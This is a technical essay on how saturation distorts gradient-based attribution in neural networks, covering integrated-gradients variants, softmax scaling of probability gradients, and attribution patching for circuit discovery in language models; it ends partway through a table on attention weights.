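Measurements of how often trained gates saturate are mixed. Karpathy and colleagues trained LSTMs to predict the next character in *War and Peace* and in the Linux source code, and called a gate saturated when its value was below 0.1 or above 0.9. In the second and third layers, many gates were nearly always saturated, including some forget gates that almost never dropped below 0.9. First-layer gates saturated much less in every model, which the researchers could not explain. *Distributed Deep Learning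 Models for Wireless Signal Classification with Low-Cost Spectrum Sensors* (2017) also found little saturation in the first layer of an LSTM that classified radio signals. *Towards Binary-Valued Gates for Robust LSTM Training* (2018) found that gate values in an LSTM trained to translate German into English were spread fairly evenly between 0 and 1.

The gates counted as saturated may be far less extreme than Hao's. A sigmoid at 0.9 still has 36% of its maximum slope, so a gate that only just counts as saturated weakens the gradient by a factor of less than three. A gradient that passes through many such gates could shrink a lot, but gate counts alone can't establish that a trained network loses important words.

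Recent work on recurrent models mostly concerns Mamba, which also carries a state from step to step and uses the input to compute how much to keep and how much to add. In *MambaLRP*, Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024) found that gradient × input scores in trained Mamba models often add up to a value far from the output. They trace this mismatch to three parts of the design, none of which has to be saturated to cause it. For example, when a gate multiplies two quantities that both grow in proportion to the input, gradient × input credits the product once through each factor and so counts it twice.

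In *MambaLIFT*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Kakati and Puhan (2026) tested attribution methods on VMamba, an image classifier of this type. They replaced pixels with a mean colour, starting once from the highest-ranked pixels and once from the lowest-ranked, and measured the difference between the two effects on the logit. On 1,000 photographs and the smaller of two models, gradient × input scored 0.12, compared with 0.01 for a random ranking. Integrated gradients scored 0.42 with a mean-colour baseline and 2.54 with noise baselines, and their own extension of DeepLIFT scored 4.16.

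Saturation may have contributed to this very poor result for gradient × input, but SmoothGrad reached 1.36 without evaluating gradients near a baseline. If the photograph lay on a wide plateau, most of SmoothGrad's noisy copies should have been on it too, so erratic gradients are at least as likely an explanation. Kakati and Puhan did not measure how close VMamba's internal units were to their limits, which would be necessary to distinguish the two explanations.

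## ImageNet classifiers whose output is flat while their gradients are not small

A network's output can level off while its gradients remain large and erratic. Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, found this in three ImageNet classifiers, Inception-v3, ResNet-50 and VGG-19. As with GoogLeNet, most of the rise in the score usually came well before the end of the path from the baseline to the photograph. But the gradients on the rest of the path were far from zero, and integrated gradients adds up the gradients along the whole path. The flat part usually affected the attributions more than the part where the score rose.

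### Splitting the path where the output levels off

For each of 2,500 photographs from ImageNet's validation set, the researchers computed integrated gradients for the logit of the labelled class. The baseline was an image of zeros, which is grey in the networks' colour scale, and each path had 200 steps.

They split each path at a point α*, where 90% of the change in output is complete. Formally, α* is the smallest α for which

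F(x′ + α(x − x′)) > F(x′) + 0.9 × (F(x) − F(x′)).

Left IG integrates from 0 to α*, and Right IG integrates from α* to 1. Their sum is ordinary integrated gradients. By completeness, the attributions in Left IG sum to 90% of the change in output, and those in Right IG sum to the other 10%.

| | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average α* | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| Size of Right IG divided by size of Left IG | 2.48 | 1.77 | 1.73 |
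| Cosine similarity, Left IG and Right IG | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| Cosine similarity, Left IG and the full method | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Cosine similarity, Right IG and the full method | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

In Inception-v3, the last 72% of the path (Right IG) produces only a tenth of the change in output, but the L2 norm of its attributions, the square root of the sum of their squares, is two and a half times that of the first 28% (Left IG). The two sets of attributions also point in different directions, as measured by cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. In all three networks, the attribution map for the whole path resembles Right IG more than Left IG.

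Moving the split to 99% of the change lowers the size ratios to 1.57, 1.05 and 0.76, so the stretch that produces the last 1% of the change still outweighs everything before it in two of the three networks.

Individual gradients are smaller on the flat part than on the rising part, and Miglani and colleagues attribute the flat part's large total gradient to its length. The averages fit this explanation for Inception-v3, where the flat part is about 2.6 times as long as the rising part. In VGG-19 the two parts are about equally long on average, so length is a less obvious explanation, although a few photographs with a very early α* could raise the average ratio.

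The split marks the first time the output passes 90%, but the output could then overshoot and come back down, leaving a net change of 10% over a stretch that isn't flat. The researchers plot the logit and the size of the gradient for one photograph, of a harvester. After α = 0.33, the logit does stay nearly constant while the size of the gradient stays well above zero. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2021) shows the same pattern for another photograph from about α = 0.3 onward, and describes the gradient's norm as an order of magnitude larger than the slope along the path. Neither paper reports what share of photographs behave this way.

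### A zero slope with a large gradient

The gradient can be large even where the output is flat along a path. Flatness means only that the slope along the path is near zero, and that slope is a sum of positive and negative terms that can cancel. For example, if the partial derivatives are 3 and −3 and the path runs in the direction (1, 1), the slope is 3 − 3 = 0, but the gradient's norm is √18, or about 4.2.

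In an image, the slope along the path can be small without any such exact balance. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 input values, and the path follows just one direction in that space. If the gradient pointed in a random direction, the slope along the path would typically be about 1/388 (one over the square root of 150,528) of what it would be if the gradient pointed straight along the path. The output could therefore look flat simply because the gradient's direction is unrelated to the path's.

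According to Kapishnikov and colleagues, this happens in a classifier because every image on the path is very close to other images with much higher or much lower scores. The output must change steeply toward those images, even where it barely changes along the path.

A brightness curve can therefore support the claim that the output is saturated, but not the separate claim that the gradient is near zero. In the 2016 photograph of the reflex camera, the average absolute gradient did fall nearly to zero, but this was the gradient of a probability, and the softmax scales that gradient down when the probability is close to 1. Miglani and colleagues used logits, so the softmax did not shrink their gradients.

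A large gradient norm doesn't rule out false negatives either. Some inputs must have large partial derivatives, but they may not be the inputs that produced the score. The low similarity between Left IG and Right IG suggests that, in these classifiers, they often aren't. A pixel that helped raise the score can have a near-zero gradient at the full photograph while thousands of other pixels have large gradients.

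### Cancelling evidence and noise

It is tempting to dismiss any gradient on a flat stretch as noise, but a small function shows that it can be accurate. Add two opposing terms to the capped sum:

F(x₁, x₂) = min(x₁ + x₂, 1) + 3x₁ − 3x₂,

with an input of (1, 1) and a baseline of (0, 0). Along the path, the opposing terms cancel, so the output rises from 0 to 1 by α = 0.5 and then stays at 1. The gradient is (4, −2) on the rise and (3, −3) on the plateau.

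| | x₁ | x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| Left IG (α from 0 to 0.45) | 1.8 | −0.9 | 0.9 |
| Right IG (α from 0.45 to 1) | 1.7 | −1.6 | 0.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 3.5 | −2.5 | 1 |
| Fall in output when only this input is removed | 3 | −3 | |

Right IG is slightly larger than Left IG here, as in the real networks, but none of Right IG is noise. The input x₁ raises the output, x₂ lowers it, and the gradient at the input matches the effect of removing each one alone. Gradient × input misses only the capped sum's contribution of ½ for each input. Discarding the plateau would reduce x₁'s score by roughly half and x₂'s by more than half.

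To investigate whether a classifier's plateau contains real opposing evidence like this or mostly noise, Miglani and colleagues set pixels to zero, 10% of them at a time, once from the highest-ranked down and once from the lowest-ranked up. They then measured the area between the two output curves. A larger area means the pixels ranked as important affected the output more than the others did, and an area of zero means the order made no difference.

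| Network | Left IG | Right IG | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.284 | 0.157 | 0.249 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.171 | 0.088 | 0.146 |
| VGG-19 | 0.142 | 0.081 | 0.128 |

Right IG scores a little over half as much as Left IG, so the plateau gradients contain information. But adding them to Left IG lowers its score by 10% to 14%, whereas in the small function adding them gives the correct answer. The plateau gradients were also less stable under small random changes to each photograph. The largest change in Left IG was on average 53% to 77% of its original size, depending on the network, compared with 67% to 91% for Right IG.

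These results suggest that the flat part contains weak or cancelling signal mixed with a lot of noise. They don't show that saturation itself causes the noise, because the two parts of the path also differ in how close their images are to the baseline.

### Left IG and Guided IG

The simplest fix is to use Left IG alone. It requires no new gradients, only the output at each step to find α*. However, the attributions then account for 90% of the change in output instead of all of it, and the 90% threshold is itself a choice. Leaving out the plateau also removes any cancelling evidence there along with the noise.

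Guided IG, the method Kapishnikov and colleagues propose, keeps the whole change in output but bends the path. Its rule is greedy:

1. Start at the baseline and compute the gradient.
2. Among the pixels that have not yet reached their values in the photograph, choose the 10% with the smallest absolute partial derivatives.
3. Move only those pixels toward their final values.
4. Compute the gradient again and repeat until every pixel has arrived.

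A pixel adds little to the attributions if it moves while its derivative is small. A pixel with a large but irrelevant derivative moves later, when its derivative may have shrunk. Completeness still holds because it holds for any path.

The researchers checked the resulting maps against objects that people had marked in the photographs. They measured the probability that a pixel inside the marked area ranks above one outside it, which is 0.5 for a random map. On ImageNet with an Inception network, Guided IG scored 0.712, integrated gradients scored 0.655, and an edge detector, which does not use the network, scored 0.610. On another dataset, Open Images, Guided IG scored 0.630, but integrated gradients scored 0.557, below the edge detector's 0.606.

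They also ran each method around a closed loop, from a photograph through two random points and back. They argue that the correct attribution for such a loop is zero, because each loop and its reverse cancel when averaged over all loops. Guided IG's squared error was about a fifth to a quarter of integrated gradients'. The test favours Guided IG because its rule is designed to keep attributions small, and a method that always returned zero would score perfectly.

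Guided IG has two drawbacks. Each step depends on the gradient from the step before, so the steps for one image can't run in parallel. The path can also move too far from the straight line. On retina photographs used to diagnose diabetic eye disease, Guided IG scored 0.619, compared with 0.833 for integrated gradients and 0.643 for the edge detector. Forcing the path through 20 points on the straight line raised Guided IG's score to 0.863 but slightly lowered its score on ImageNet.

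### Weighting gradients by the rise in output

Integrated Decision Gradients, from Walker and colleagues, keeps the straight path but multiplies each gradient by the slope of the output at that point. Gradients from the steep part count heavily, and gradients from a perfectly flat part count for nothing. Writing g(α) for the output along the path, the attribution of input i is

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂xᵢ) × g′(α) dα.

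The method also uses its steps more efficiently. It first evaluates the output at 50 evenly spaced points, then computes gradients at 50 points, mostly where the output rose. On ResNet-101, Walker and colleagues deleted pixels in order of importance and measured the area under the output curve, where lower is better. Their method scored 0.108, Left IG 0.148, Guided IG 0.155 and integrated gradients 0.181. In a smaller comparison, better-placed steps alone improved integrated gradients from 0.167 to 0.146, and the weighting with evenly spaced steps improved it to 0.135.

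The method loses completeness because its attributions sum to ∫₀¹ g′(α)² dα, which generally differs from the change in output. For f(x) = 3x at x = 2, with a baseline of 0, the output changes by 6 but the attribution is 36. This is a counterexample to Walker and colleagues' argument that the method keeps completeness whenever the function never decreases. The total also grows when the output rises more abruptly, so scores from two photographs are not comparable.

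Squaring the slope also gives positive credit to a pixel that pulled the score down when the output falls along part of the path, because the weight there is negative.

The weighting can even create false negatives where the gradient had none. For example, F = 3x₁ − 3x₂ is 0 along the whole path from a baseline of (0, 0) to (1, 1), so every weight is 0 and both inputs get an attribution of 0. Yet removing x₁ lowers the output by 3 and removing x₂ raises it by 3, and gradient × input gives exactly 3 and −3. Walker and colleagues treat "no contribution where the output is flat" as a desirable axiom, but it is desirable only if evidence that cancels out doesn't matter.

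### A path built from another image

As with the min function, a straight path can miss an input even when every gradient on it is accurate. *IG²* (Zhuo and Ge, 2024) gives the example of max(x₁, x₂ − 1) at (3, 3). On the straight path from (0, 0), the two inputs are equal, so x₁ exceeds x₂ − 1 and the derivative with respect to x₂ is zero everywhere on the path. Integrated gradients therefore attributes all 3 units of output to x₁, and neither Left IG nor the weighting by slope can give x₂ any credit.

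Zhuo and Ge consider a score of zero for x₂ unintuitive. Removing x₂ alone leaves the output at 3, but if x₁ were missing, x₂ would keep the output at 2. The Shapley value therefore gives 2 to x₁ and 1 to x₂.

IG² builds its path backward, starting from the photograph. The user picks a reference image from another class, and each step alters the photograph so that the values in the network's second-to-last layer move closer to the reference's. The altered images form the path, and the last one is the baseline. IG² then integrates the gradients of the original class's score along that path.

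In the example, the search ends at (0, 1), and x₂ gets a non-zero score only because the path is bent. On a straight line from (0, 1) to (3, 3), x₁ equals 3α and x₂ − 1 equals 2α, so the derivative with respect to x₂ is still zero everywhere after the start.

On ImageNet with Inception-v3, IG² scored 0.805 against human annotations, compared with 0.599 for Guided IG and 0.536 for integrated gradients. Its main drawback is the reference. Zhuo and Ge found that the attributions depend on the reference's class, with similar classes giving cleaner but less complete maps, so they average over several references. The attributions still sum to the difference in output between the input and the reference, but the reference is an artificial image constructed with the network's help. Zhuo and Ge note that the search for this reference follows the same procedure as an adversarial attack, which looks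 for changes that make a network misclassify an image.

A later comparison, in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, was less favourable to IG². It gives a method a higher score when the output recovers quickly as important pixels are restored and falls quickly as they are removed. On ImageNet, Guided IG scored higher than IG² on ResNet-18 (0.251 against 0.182) and Inception-v3 (0.303 against 0.257), but lower on VGG-16. On flower photographs with ResNet-18, IG² scored 0.019, compared with 0.177 for integrated gradients and 0.122 for gradient × input.

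### Assumptions shared by methods and tests

Ablation tests often replace pixels with the attribution method's own baseline, as the 2016 test on GoogLeNet did. Miglani and colleagues used zero for both the replacement value and the baseline. Left IG takes its gradients from the images nearest that baseline, and the half-ablated images in the test also contain many baseline pixels. Some of Left IG's advantage over Right IG could come from this similarity. Walker and colleagues also replace deleted pixels with black and integrate from a black image.

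Murphy and Shrestha's results show how much an attribution method's score can depend on the test. In one test, they ranked pixels by absolute attribution and replaced them with blurred ones. On ResNet-50, Blur Integrated Gradients, whose path consists of blurred photographs, had the highest score, 0.199, while ordinary integrated gradients scored 0.080. In another test, they removed random sets of pixels and correlated the change in the logit with the sum of each set's attributions. Blur Integrated Gradients then scored 0.003 and ordinary integrated gradients 0.020.

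Tests based on ranking also don't measure the size of the scores. Integrated Decision Gradients doesn't do worse on them for turning a change of 6 into an attribution of 36, because multiplying every pixel's score by the same factor leaves the order of the pixels unchanged.

The spectral paper uses several tests to reduce its dependence on any one of them. In one test, it retrains a network on images with the highest-ranked pixels replaced, so that the network can learn to ignore the replacement colour. If accuracy still falls sharply, the pixels probably contained information that the network needed. But this test measures which information is useful for learning the task, and the original network may have used different information.

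### Paths proposed in 2026

The spectral method uses singular value decomposition to split the difference between the photograph and the baseline into components, then adds the largest components first. On the recovery test, it scored 0.342 on ImageNet with ResNet-18, compared with 0.159 for integrated gradients, and took about 16% longer. Its advantage depends on the structure of photographs. In a pilot study on text, it came close to matching integrated gradients only when its settings made the components enter at nearly the same time.

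Reveal-IG, Murphy and Shrestha's averaging method, starts with pure noise and ends with the photograph plus a little noise. They tested it on ResNet-50 with newer weights and on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. The middle columns below show the results of restoring and removing the pixels that each method scored as supporting the class. The last two columns show the results of the correlation test with random sets of pixels.

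| Method | Supporting pixels, ResNet-50 | Supporting pixels, ViT-B/16 | Random sets, ResNet-50 | Random sets, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.076 | 0.209 | 0.020 | 0.023 |
| Guided IG | 0.104 | 0.243 | 0.036 | 0.034 |
| Integrated Decision Gradients | 0.100 | 0.260 | 0.021 | 0.025 |
| Reveal-IG | 0.234 | 0.495 | 0.080 | 0.081 |

Guided IG and Integrated Decision Gradients improve on integrated gradients in every column, although some of the differences are tiny. Reveal-IG does much better, but its best correlation with the effects of removing random sets of pixels is only 0.08. By that measure, all these maps are still poor estimates of how much each pixel contributed.

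Reveal-IG takes about seven times as long as integrated gradients on ResNet-50. Its completeness applies to the network's average output for noisy images, not to its output for the photograph itself. When Murphy and Shrestha reduced the noise remaining at the end of the path almost to zero, the score fell from 0.234 to 0.124. This fits the finding that gradients close to a clean photograph are erratic, and suggests that averaging can recover some of the information in them.

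One of Murphy and Shrestha's measurements seems to conflict with the 2020 result. Averaged over 100 photographs, integrated gradients accumulated most of its absolute attribution early in the path, but in the earlier study most of the attribution came after α*. Both can be true because α* is often early, so a gradient at α = 0.4 could count as both early and past α*. The studies also measure attribution differently, since Murphy and Shrestha add up the absolute size of every step, while Miglani and colleagues take the size of the sum, in which erratic steps can cancel.

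The evidence on current vision models is incomplete. The vision transformer results compare the quality of finished maps, and they don't show how large a transformer's gradients are where its output is flat. The three networks in the 2020 study come from papers published between 2014 and 2016.

### Plotting the output and the gradient together

Miglani and colleagues recommend that anyone using integrated gradients plot both the output and the size of the gradient along the path. This takes almost no extra computation, since the method already computes the output and the gradient at every step.

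If the output is flat and the gradient is near zero at the end of the path, the gradient at the photograph is likely to miss inputs that produced the score. If the output is flat but the gradient is large, the researchers suggest comparing the attributions from before and after α*. It also helps to compare the sum of the terms (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F/∂xᵢ with the sum of their absolute values. If the first sum is small and the second is large, positive and negative terms are cancelling. Ablating the pixels with large positive terms separately from those with large negative terms can then help distinguish real opposing evidence from noise.

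## Confident predictions: the gradient of a probability, a log-probability or a logit

Suppose a language model reads a prompt and gives one next token a probability of 0.999. A researcher who wants to know which words led to that prediction must choose a score to differentiate: the token's logit, its probability p, or the logarithm of p. At 0.999, the last two are almost flat whatever the rest of the network is doing, because softmax has nowhere further to go. (Logits can level off too, as GoogLeNet's did, but for reasons earlier in the network.)

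### Three gradients of one prediction

Let zⱼ be the logit of token j, pⱼ its probability, and t the predicted token, so that p = pₜ. Softmax gives

p = exp(zₜ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), and so log p = zₜ − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

The gradient of the last term is the average of all the logits' gradients, weighted by their probabilities:

∇log p = ∇zₜ − Σⱼ pⱼ∇zⱼ.

That average includes the predicted token itself, with weight p. Let qⱼ = pⱼ/(1 − p) be each competitor's share of the remaining probability. Collecting the terms in ∇zₜ then gives

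∇log p = (1 − p) × D, where D = ∇zₜ − Σ qⱼ∇zⱼ, summed over the competitors only.

D is the gradient of the token's log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which measure its lead over all its competitors together. Since the derivative of log p with respect to p is 1/p, the probability's own gradient is

∇p = p × ∇log p = p(1 − p) × D.

| Score | Factor on D | p = 0.001 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
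| Log-odds | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Log-probability | 1 − p | 0.999 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Probability | p(1 − p) | 0.000999 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.000999 |

The logit's gradient, ∇zₜ, has no such factor. Taking the logarithm of the probability prevents saturation when the probability is near 0, but not when it is near 1. It would have helped with the second "ual" in the Penn Treebank example, which had a probability of 0.0062.

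Taking the logarithm can even make the estimate worse for a large change. If the probability starts at 0.999 and removing a word lowers the log-odds linearly by 10, the probability falls to 0.043.

| Score | Actual fall | Fall estimated from the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 10 | 10 |
| Log-probability | 3.14 | 0.01 |
| Probability | 0.956 | 0.01 |

The estimate is about 96 times too small for the probability and 314 times too small for the log-probability.

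The same formula shows that the fireboat's gradient was tiny mostly because of softmax. GoogLeNet gave that photograph a probability of 0.999961, so p(1 − p) is 0.000039. The slope of the brightness curve was 0.000046, and dividing it by 0.000039 gives a slope of about 1.2 for the log-odds. The log-odds must have risen by more than 10 between the black image and the photograph, so 1.2 is well below their average slope, and they had flattened too.

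### What the shrinking changes

The factor is the same for every feature of a given input. With two classes, D is the gradient of z₁ − z₂, so differentiating the probability multiplies every feature's gradient by the same number and doesn't change their ranking. For example, this factor can't explain the misplaced bright pixels in the reflex camera's gradient map. It was about 0.006 for every pixel, so a map of the log-odds gradient would have had the same pattern.

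Using log-probability instead of log-odds does change comparisons between inputs. If a word has a log-odds gradient of 1 in each of two prompts, and the model's output probabilities are 0.9 and 0.999, the word's log-probability gradients are 0.1 and 0.001. An average of log-probability gradients over many prompts therefore mostly reflects the prompts on which the model was less certain.

Integrated gradients of a probability also multiplies the log-odds gradient at each point on the path by p(1 − p), where p is the probability at that point. Miglani and colleagues used logits in their experiments, but they also analysed softmax. Ignoring the competing classes' terms, they concluded that it can either mute or amplify the plateau's gradients, depending on the value at which the probability settles.

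If the probability p settles at 0.9999, the weight p(1 − p) on the plateau is about 0.0001, compared with 0.25 where the curve crosses 0.5 on the way up. The noisy plateau then contributes very little, much as in Left IG. If p settles at 0.5, the plateau gets the largest possible weight, about 25 times that of a point where p is 0.01. This amplifies the plateau only relative to other points, since the weight never exceeds ¼.

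### A doubled contribution with half the score

Replacing derivatives with finite differences avoids the near-zero slope, but the ceiling still distorts the scores. In their 2017 paper, Shrikumar and colleagues return to σ(x₁ + x₂), where two inputs share a fixed rise in the output, and this time x₁ doubles as well:

| | x₁ = 50, x₂ = 0 | x₁ = 100, x₂ = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Logit, x₁ + x₂ | 50 | 200 |
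| Output | almost 1 | almost 1 |
| DeepLIFT score of x₁ for the output | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| DeepLIFT score of x₁ for the logit | 50 | 100 |

(The paper mistakenly says the output in the right-hand column is close to 0.) The contribution of x₁ to the logit doubles, while its score for the output halves. Someone comparing the output scores would conclude that x₁ mattered less in the second case.

Shrikumar and colleagues again recommend scoring the logit instead, and for a softmax they add a correction: from each input's contribution to a class, subtract its mean contribution to all n classes,

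C′(x→c) = C(x→c) − (1/n) Σₖ C(x→k).

The correction is needed because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax output unchanged. Without it, an input that raises every logit by 5 would get a score of 5 for the predicted class despite not affecting the prediction. In the digit-changing test, subtracting the score for a 3 from the score for an 8 removed any shared amount automatically.

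### The cost of using logits

Subtracting the mean logit removes shifts common to every class, but it gives every class equal weight. In a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, nearly all the tokens are irrelevant to any given prediction.

A hypothetical model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", and "Lyon" is one of the competitors. The word "France" raises the logits of both cities with a slope of 1. The word "capital" lowers the logit of "Lyon" with a slope of 1 and does not affect that of "Paris". Neither word affects any other token's logit.

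| Score | "France" | "capital" |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of "Paris" | 1 | 0 |
| The same, minus the mean over 50,000 tokens | 0.99996 | 0.00002 |
| Log-odds, if "Lyon" has 90% of the remaining probability | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Log-odds, if "Lyon" has 10% of the remaining probability | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Logit of "Paris" minus logit of "Lyon" | 0 | 1 |

When the plain logit is used as the target, "capital" scores zero, although the word makes "Paris" more probable by lowering a competitor's logit. This false negative involves no saturation. An input can also raise the predicted token's logit by 2 and its closest competitor's by 3. Its score is then positive, although it made the prediction less likely.

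Log-odds avoid both errors, but their ranking depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the competitors. When p is 0.999, only 0.001 remains, and the two log-odds rows differ only in whether "Lyon" has a probability of 0.0009 or 0.0001. This small change reverses the order of the two words. The probability and log-probability rankings depend on that division in the same way, because their gradients are multiples of D.

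The last row is the logit difference, a common choice in research on language models. It equals log(p₁/p₂) for the two tokens, so the softmax denominator cancels and the gradient has no shrinking factor. This gradient measures only what makes the model favor "Paris" over "Lyon", and "France" correctly receives no attribution for that preference.

### A score whose gradient is exactly zero

The choice of score matters especially in circuit discovery, the search for the small set of a model's internal components and connections (its circuit) that perform a particular task. The usual test, activation patching, runs the model on a prompt, replaces one internal value with its value from an altered prompt, and measures the change in the output. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 connections in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, so testing them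 all this way is slow. Attribution patching estimates all the changes at once by multiplying each difference in value by the gradient at the original prompt. The paper points out that this is essentially gradient × input, with the altered prompt as the baseline.

One popular score for activation patching compares the whole output before and after the change. If p is the original distribution over tokens and r the altered one, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

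KL = Σⱼ pⱼ log(pⱼ/rⱼ).

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It needs no choice of a right or wrong answer, so it works for any task. To differentiate it, hold p fixed and write log rⱼ in terms of the altered model's logits. The derivative with respect to the logit of token k is

∂KL/∂zₖ = rₖ − pₖ.

In the unaltered model, r equals p, so all these derivatives are zero. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to every component is also zero, no matter how important the component is or how confident the model is.

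Earlier work on circuits had recommended KL divergence, but Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) switched to task-specific scores, such as the logit difference, in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*. They explain that the unaltered model sits at the global minimum of KL divergence, where its gradient is zero. KL divergence still works as a measure of finite changes, and a slower method that used it with real patching outperformed attribution patching on one of their three tasks.

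The gradient of the KL divergence is zero because the divergence is at a minimum, not on a plateau, so second derivatives would detect the curvature. For a very confident model, though, there is little practical difference between using KL and using the log-probability. In the earlier example, where the probability of a token falls from 0.999 to 0.043, the KL divergence is 3.13 if there are only two tokens, almost the same as the fall of 3.14 in the log-probability. The gradient estimates of these changes are 0 for KL and 0.01 for the log-probability. The two scores differ more when the model is less certain. At p = 0.5, the gradient of the log-probability is half that of the log-odds, while the gradient of KL is still zero.

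Hanna and colleagues avoid the zero gradient by using integrated gradients. Their method, EAP-IG, averages gradients over five inputs that blend the altered prompt's embeddings with the original's, and KL has a non-zero gradient on a blend. But the fifth input in their formula is the original prompt itself, so with KL only four of the five contribute.

Their results also contain a hint about the other scores. They tested six tasks on GPT-2 small, judging a circuit by how well the model still performed when everything outside the circuit took its values from the altered prompt. The integrated version found better circuits than a single gradient did on all three tasks that used a difference in probabilities. Of the three that used a logit difference, only one, naming the country of a given capital, showed a clear gap. Softmax saturation could produce this pattern, but the tasks differ in many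 other ways. In one of the probability tasks, naming a word's category, they kept inputs with a probability difference as low as 0.1, so the model was often far from certain. Running each task with both kinds of score would be a better test.

### Scores in recent circuit research

Researchers still differ over which score to use. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) used the negative log-probability of the right token. They note that the logit difference is linear in the final logits, so it might make attribution patching look better than it is. The logit difference also depends on which wrong answer the researcher picks, and that choice may not mean much when several answers are plausible.

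They compared rankings under three scores on Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters, and report some evidence that the choice of score makes little difference. One comparison used a single pair of prompts, for which the formulas predict roughly this result because the softmax factor is the same for every component. The other averaged over 120 pairs, so the factor could vary, but all the prompts followed one template and may have produced similar levels of confidence. The finding may not hold for a set of prompts where only some have near-certain answers.

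Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, name the logit difference and the log-probability as possible scores, and use the log-probability of the correct token in their experiments. They argue that the main error in attribution patching comes from nonlinear steps downstream of the patched component, and correct for it by adding the second-order term of the Taylor expansion. The final softmax is one of those downstream steps. Its effect is easy to isolate in the example where the log-odds fall by 10 in a straight line:

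| Estimate of the change in log-probability | Size |
|---|---|
| Gradient at p = 0.999 | 0.01 |
| Gradient and second-order term at p = 0.999 | 0.06 |
| The same, in five smaller steps | 3.09 |
| Actual change | 3.14 |
| Gradient at the other end, where p = 0.043 | 9.57 |

A single correction at the confident end barely helps, because the factor 1 − p shrinks the second derivative as well as the first. Dividing the change into steps, which Zhang and Wang also propose, works much better. The estimate also depends on which prompt the gradient is taken at. In the last row, it is taken at the altered prompt, where the prediction isn't confident and the log-probability isn't saturated, and the estimate is about three times too large instead of 300 times too small.

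*Beyond Patching* (2026) describes a version of EAP-IG that uses KL divergence, so it doesn't need a logit difference designed for each task. It also optimises the quantity that researchers usually use to judge the finished circuit. It still needs an altered prompt that lines up with the original, because the blended inputs between the two give KL a nonzero gradient.

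## Attention in language models: keys and queries that matter but get almost no gradient

Differentiating a logit avoids the softmax at the end of a language model, but every attention head also contains a softmax that can saturate. When it does, the parts of the model that direct the head's attention can get almost no gradient, even if the prediction depends on them.

### Queries, keys and values

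An attention head copies information from some positions in a text to others. At every position, it computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector from the model's internal state there. The attention score aⱼ is the dot product of the current position's query with the key at position j, usually divided by a constant. A softmax turns the scores into positive attention weights sⱼ that sum to 1. The head's output at the current position is the weighted sum of the values, Σⱼ sⱼvⱼ. The query and keys determine where the head copies from, and the values determine what it copies. An attention weight therefore works much like a gate in an LSTM, except that the weights share a fixed total.

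### Activation patching and attribution patching

Activation patching can test whether a component such as a key matters. It replaces n(x), the component's value on the original prompt x, with n(x′), its value on an altered prompt x′. If L is the output score, the effect of the component is

L(x, with n(x) replaced by n(x′)) − L(x).

Every component needs its own run. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind give the example of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. It has 2.7 billion neurons to test on a 1,024-token prompt, counting each neuron separately at each position.

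Attribution patching estimates the same effect from a gradient:

(n(x′) − n(x)) · ∂L/∂n, with the derivative taken on the original prompt.

Two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for every component at once. Kramár and colleagues recommend using it as a filter, then actually patching the components with the largest estimates. This second step exposes false positives but misses false negatives, because it skips components with estimates near zero.

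### The gradient of an attention score

Let z be the output logit, and let gⱼ = ∂z/∂sⱼ be its gradient with respect to the attention weight at position j. Raising the score aⱼ raises sⱼ and lowers all the other weights. The softmax derivatives are

∂sⱼ/∂aⱼ = sⱼ(1 − sⱼ), and ∂sₖ/∂aⱼ = −sⱼsₖ for k ≠ j.

By the chain rule,

∂z/∂aⱼ = sⱼ(1 − sⱼ)gⱼ − Σₖ≠ⱼ sⱼsₖgₖ.

The weights sum to 1, so 1 − sⱼ is the sum of all the other weights. Substituting this gives

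∂z/∂aⱼ = sⱼ Σₖ sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ).

Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, derive the formula in this form. If ḡ is the average of g over the other positions, weighted by their attention weights, it can also be written as a product:

∂z/∂aⱼ = sⱼ(1 − sⱼ) × (gⱼ − ḡ).

The first factor is the slope of a sigmoid, because a weight follows a sigmoid curve when only its own score changes. This slope is near zero when the weight is near 0 or 1. The second factor is near zero when the other heavily weighted positions affect the output in the same way as position j, so moving attention between them does not change the output.

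When the gradients for the scores are near zero, so are the gradients for the keys and queries, because both affect the output only through the scores. The gradient for a value equals the attention weight times the gradient of the head's output, so if a head puts nearly all its weight on one word, that word's value gets almost the full gradient while its key gets almost none. Similarly, in the hand-built LSTMs, the letter that supplied the content kept its credit after the letter that opened the gate had lost its own.

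### One weight near 1

Suppose there are two positions with scores of 8 and 0. The first weight is σ(8) = 0.9997. Patching the first score to −8 lowers its weight by 0.999, which moves nearly all the attention to the second position. The slope at the original score is only 0.000335, and multiplying it by the change of −16 gives an estimate of −0.005. The table compares this with less extreme scores, patching the first score to its negative each time:

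| Scores before patching | First weight before patching | Actual change in first weight | Estimate from gradient |
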